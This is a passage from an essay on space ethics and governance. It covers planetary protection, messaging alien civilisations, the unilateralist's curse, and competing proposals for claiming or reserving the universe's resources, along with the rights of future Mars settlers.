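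Planetary protection shows what they could contribute. Lawyers can explain that the treaty forbids harmful contamination, and engineers can estimate the chance of it, but neither can settle what counts as harm. According to Isaacman, COSPAR chose 1 in 10,000 because of what dry-heat sterilisation could achieve at the time, so the number is a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable. The philosopher James Schwartz asks whether the rules should protect alien life itself or only the chance to study it. If the rules exist to protect research, they can end when the research does. But if Martian microbes matter for their own sake, the 50-year period in COSPAR's proposal has no obvious justification.

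#### Messages to other civilisations

In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a three-minute message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. In 2017 a group called METI International sent a message to a star about 12 light years away, so a reply could arrive in the early 2040s. Both times, a few people acted for everyone on Earth. No treaty specifically forbids such messages.

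People who want to send messages to other civilisations argue that any civilisation able to harm us could already detect our radio signals or the oxygen in our atmosphere. Opponents reply that a powerful, targeted message is much easier to notice. In 2015, several astronomers and Elon Musk signed a statement calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. Nobody has evidence about how another civilisation would respond.

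Suppose sending a message would be a mistake, 20 groups could send one, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe. If they judge independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them sends a message. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. If a majority had to agree first, the chance would be less than one in a billion. Requiring a majority would help less if the groups shared the same blind spots, and it could also block a message worth sending.

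Anyone who sends a message to aliens imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. The message can't be recalled, whereas we can end our silence whenever we like. These are good reasons to stop a single group from deciding alone, even though ethicists can't tell us whether aliens are friendly. Because only a few observatories have powerful enough transmitters, their owners could require an outside review, much as hospitals do for experiments on patients, without waiting for a treaty. Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, since one objector could then keep humanity silent forever.

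### Three plans for the rest of the universe

Much larger choices may follow if people or their machines learn to travel between stars. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill worries about claims to resources both within the solar system and beyond it. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without using force. Nearly all other resources lie beyond the solar system. MacAskill would therefore add a clause to new space laws making travel or ownership there depend on international agreement.

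He also suggests limits that take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. That trigger needs a careful definition, because the limits could otherwise take effect before anyone has mined anything in space. The Carnegie Council panel's moderator put the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, which is already about half a percent of world output, and most of it comes from satellites that serve people on Earth.

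The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a *long reflection* in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible.

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, suggest an answer to the question that Ord would postpone. They imagine a genie that can rearrange the reachable universe in any way physics allows but can't decide what is good. They would ask it to keep Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and to turn everything else into whatever has the most moral value, such as vast numbers of happy minds. Because Earth is such a small part of the universe, people who want to protect existing life and people who want to maximize moral value would each get nearly everything they wanted. Setting aside the entire Milky Way would still leave billions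 of other galaxies.

| Plan | What has to be true | What people have to value |
|---|---|---|
| Delay claims beyond the solar system | First arrivals could keep what they took, and countries can detect and deter cheating | A fair division matters more than rewarding whoever arrives first |
| Long reflection | Waiting loses little, and more thought leads to better answers | Choosing well matters more than starting soon |
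| Earth–Cosmos Binary | Technology can remake other worlds, and the boundary around Earth will hold | Existing life is worth keeping even if something better could replace it, but most lifeless places are not |

Baum and Owe call the case for their plan strong but not definitive. They support its last premise by arguing that because turning Earth into a dead planet would be terrible, turning dead planets into Earths must be good. But the two situations differ, since leaving a dead planet alone harms nobody, whereas destroying Earth would harm the creatures that live here.

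#### Somebody has to enforce a delay

MacAskill expects countries to find restraint easier if they deal with one another repeatedly, because each can punish the other for cheating. Suppose two countries repeatedly play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, getting 3 each per round while both hold back. A country that cheats gets 4 once, then 2 per round after its rival retaliates. If there is always at least a 50% chance of another round, holding back gives a country at least as high an expected total payoff as cheating.

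This works for agreements about things like building power stations, where a country that cheats gains only a small lead. But a country that seized most of the sun's energy could become too strong to punish. It would then get 4 in every round, so the prospect of future rounds would no longer deter it. An authority strong enough to prevent this could itself become a permanent ruler. MacAskill thinks the world will probably not choose to delay, and that by default whoever grabs the resources will keep them.

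The boundary in Baum and Owe's plan has a similar weakness. The beings outside it would control vastly more resources than the people inside. The people would have to trust those beings, or the beings' original programming, for as long as the arrangement lasted.

#### Reflection may not end in agreement

Philosophers still disagree about the basics of ethics, as Baum and Owe acknowledge, so a long reflection might need a deadline or a vote to end it. Whoever set those rules would have a large influence on the result. Even if people did agree, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right if they had all learned ethics from the same AI system.

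One of Baum and Owe's variants avoids the need for agreement by dividing the universe into slices, each devoted to different values. This would satisfy people who mainly want room for their own way of life, but not someone who believes that creating minds that suffer is wrong anywhere.

#### Settlement as insurance

Musk argues that humanity is more likely to survive if it lives on more than one planet. If he is right, waiting to settle space raises the risk of extinction. Suppose a disaster that would kill everyone on Earth has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year. The risk over a thousand-year reflection is about 10%. If a self-sufficient settlement elsewhere would survive half of those disasters, going without one would lower humanity's chance of survival by about five percentage points. The loss from the expansion of the universe is trivial by comparison. Ord estimates that expansion puts about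 one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of range each year, or 0.00002% in a thousand years.

This is a good argument for a refuge, but a refuge needs only a tiny share of the solar system's resources and no claims on other stars. MacAskill and Ord could both allow one. Haramia's plan conflicts more directly with a refuge, but if the science took 20 years, the same assumptions would put the loss at only about a tenth of a percentage point. Even that estimate assumes the settlement could have supported itself during those years, which seems unlikely. Mars would also offer little protection from a hostile AI that could build its own rockets.

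#### The people who would live there

Children born to the first settlers on Mars would face risks that only their parents could agree to. Nobody knows whether a child who grew up in Martian gravity, a little over a third of Earth's, could live comfortably on Earth. Thresher points out that people in space depend on others for the air they breathe. Workers would find it very hard to strike if their employer controlled the air supply.

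People alive now will have to speak for future generations, as Baum and Owe accept, but their decisions about the universe also determine who will exist. Future people will be human if humans settle the stars, but may mostly be machines if machines do. Giving each group votes in proportion to its future numbers would therefore assume the outcome that the vote is supposed to decide.

For Mars, at least, the founders know roughly what kind of people will live there. They could prevent any employer from controlling the air supply, reserve places on ships for people who want to leave, and let adults born on Mars rewrite the founding laws. They would have to set these rules before departure, while governments on Earth could still stop the ship from leaving.
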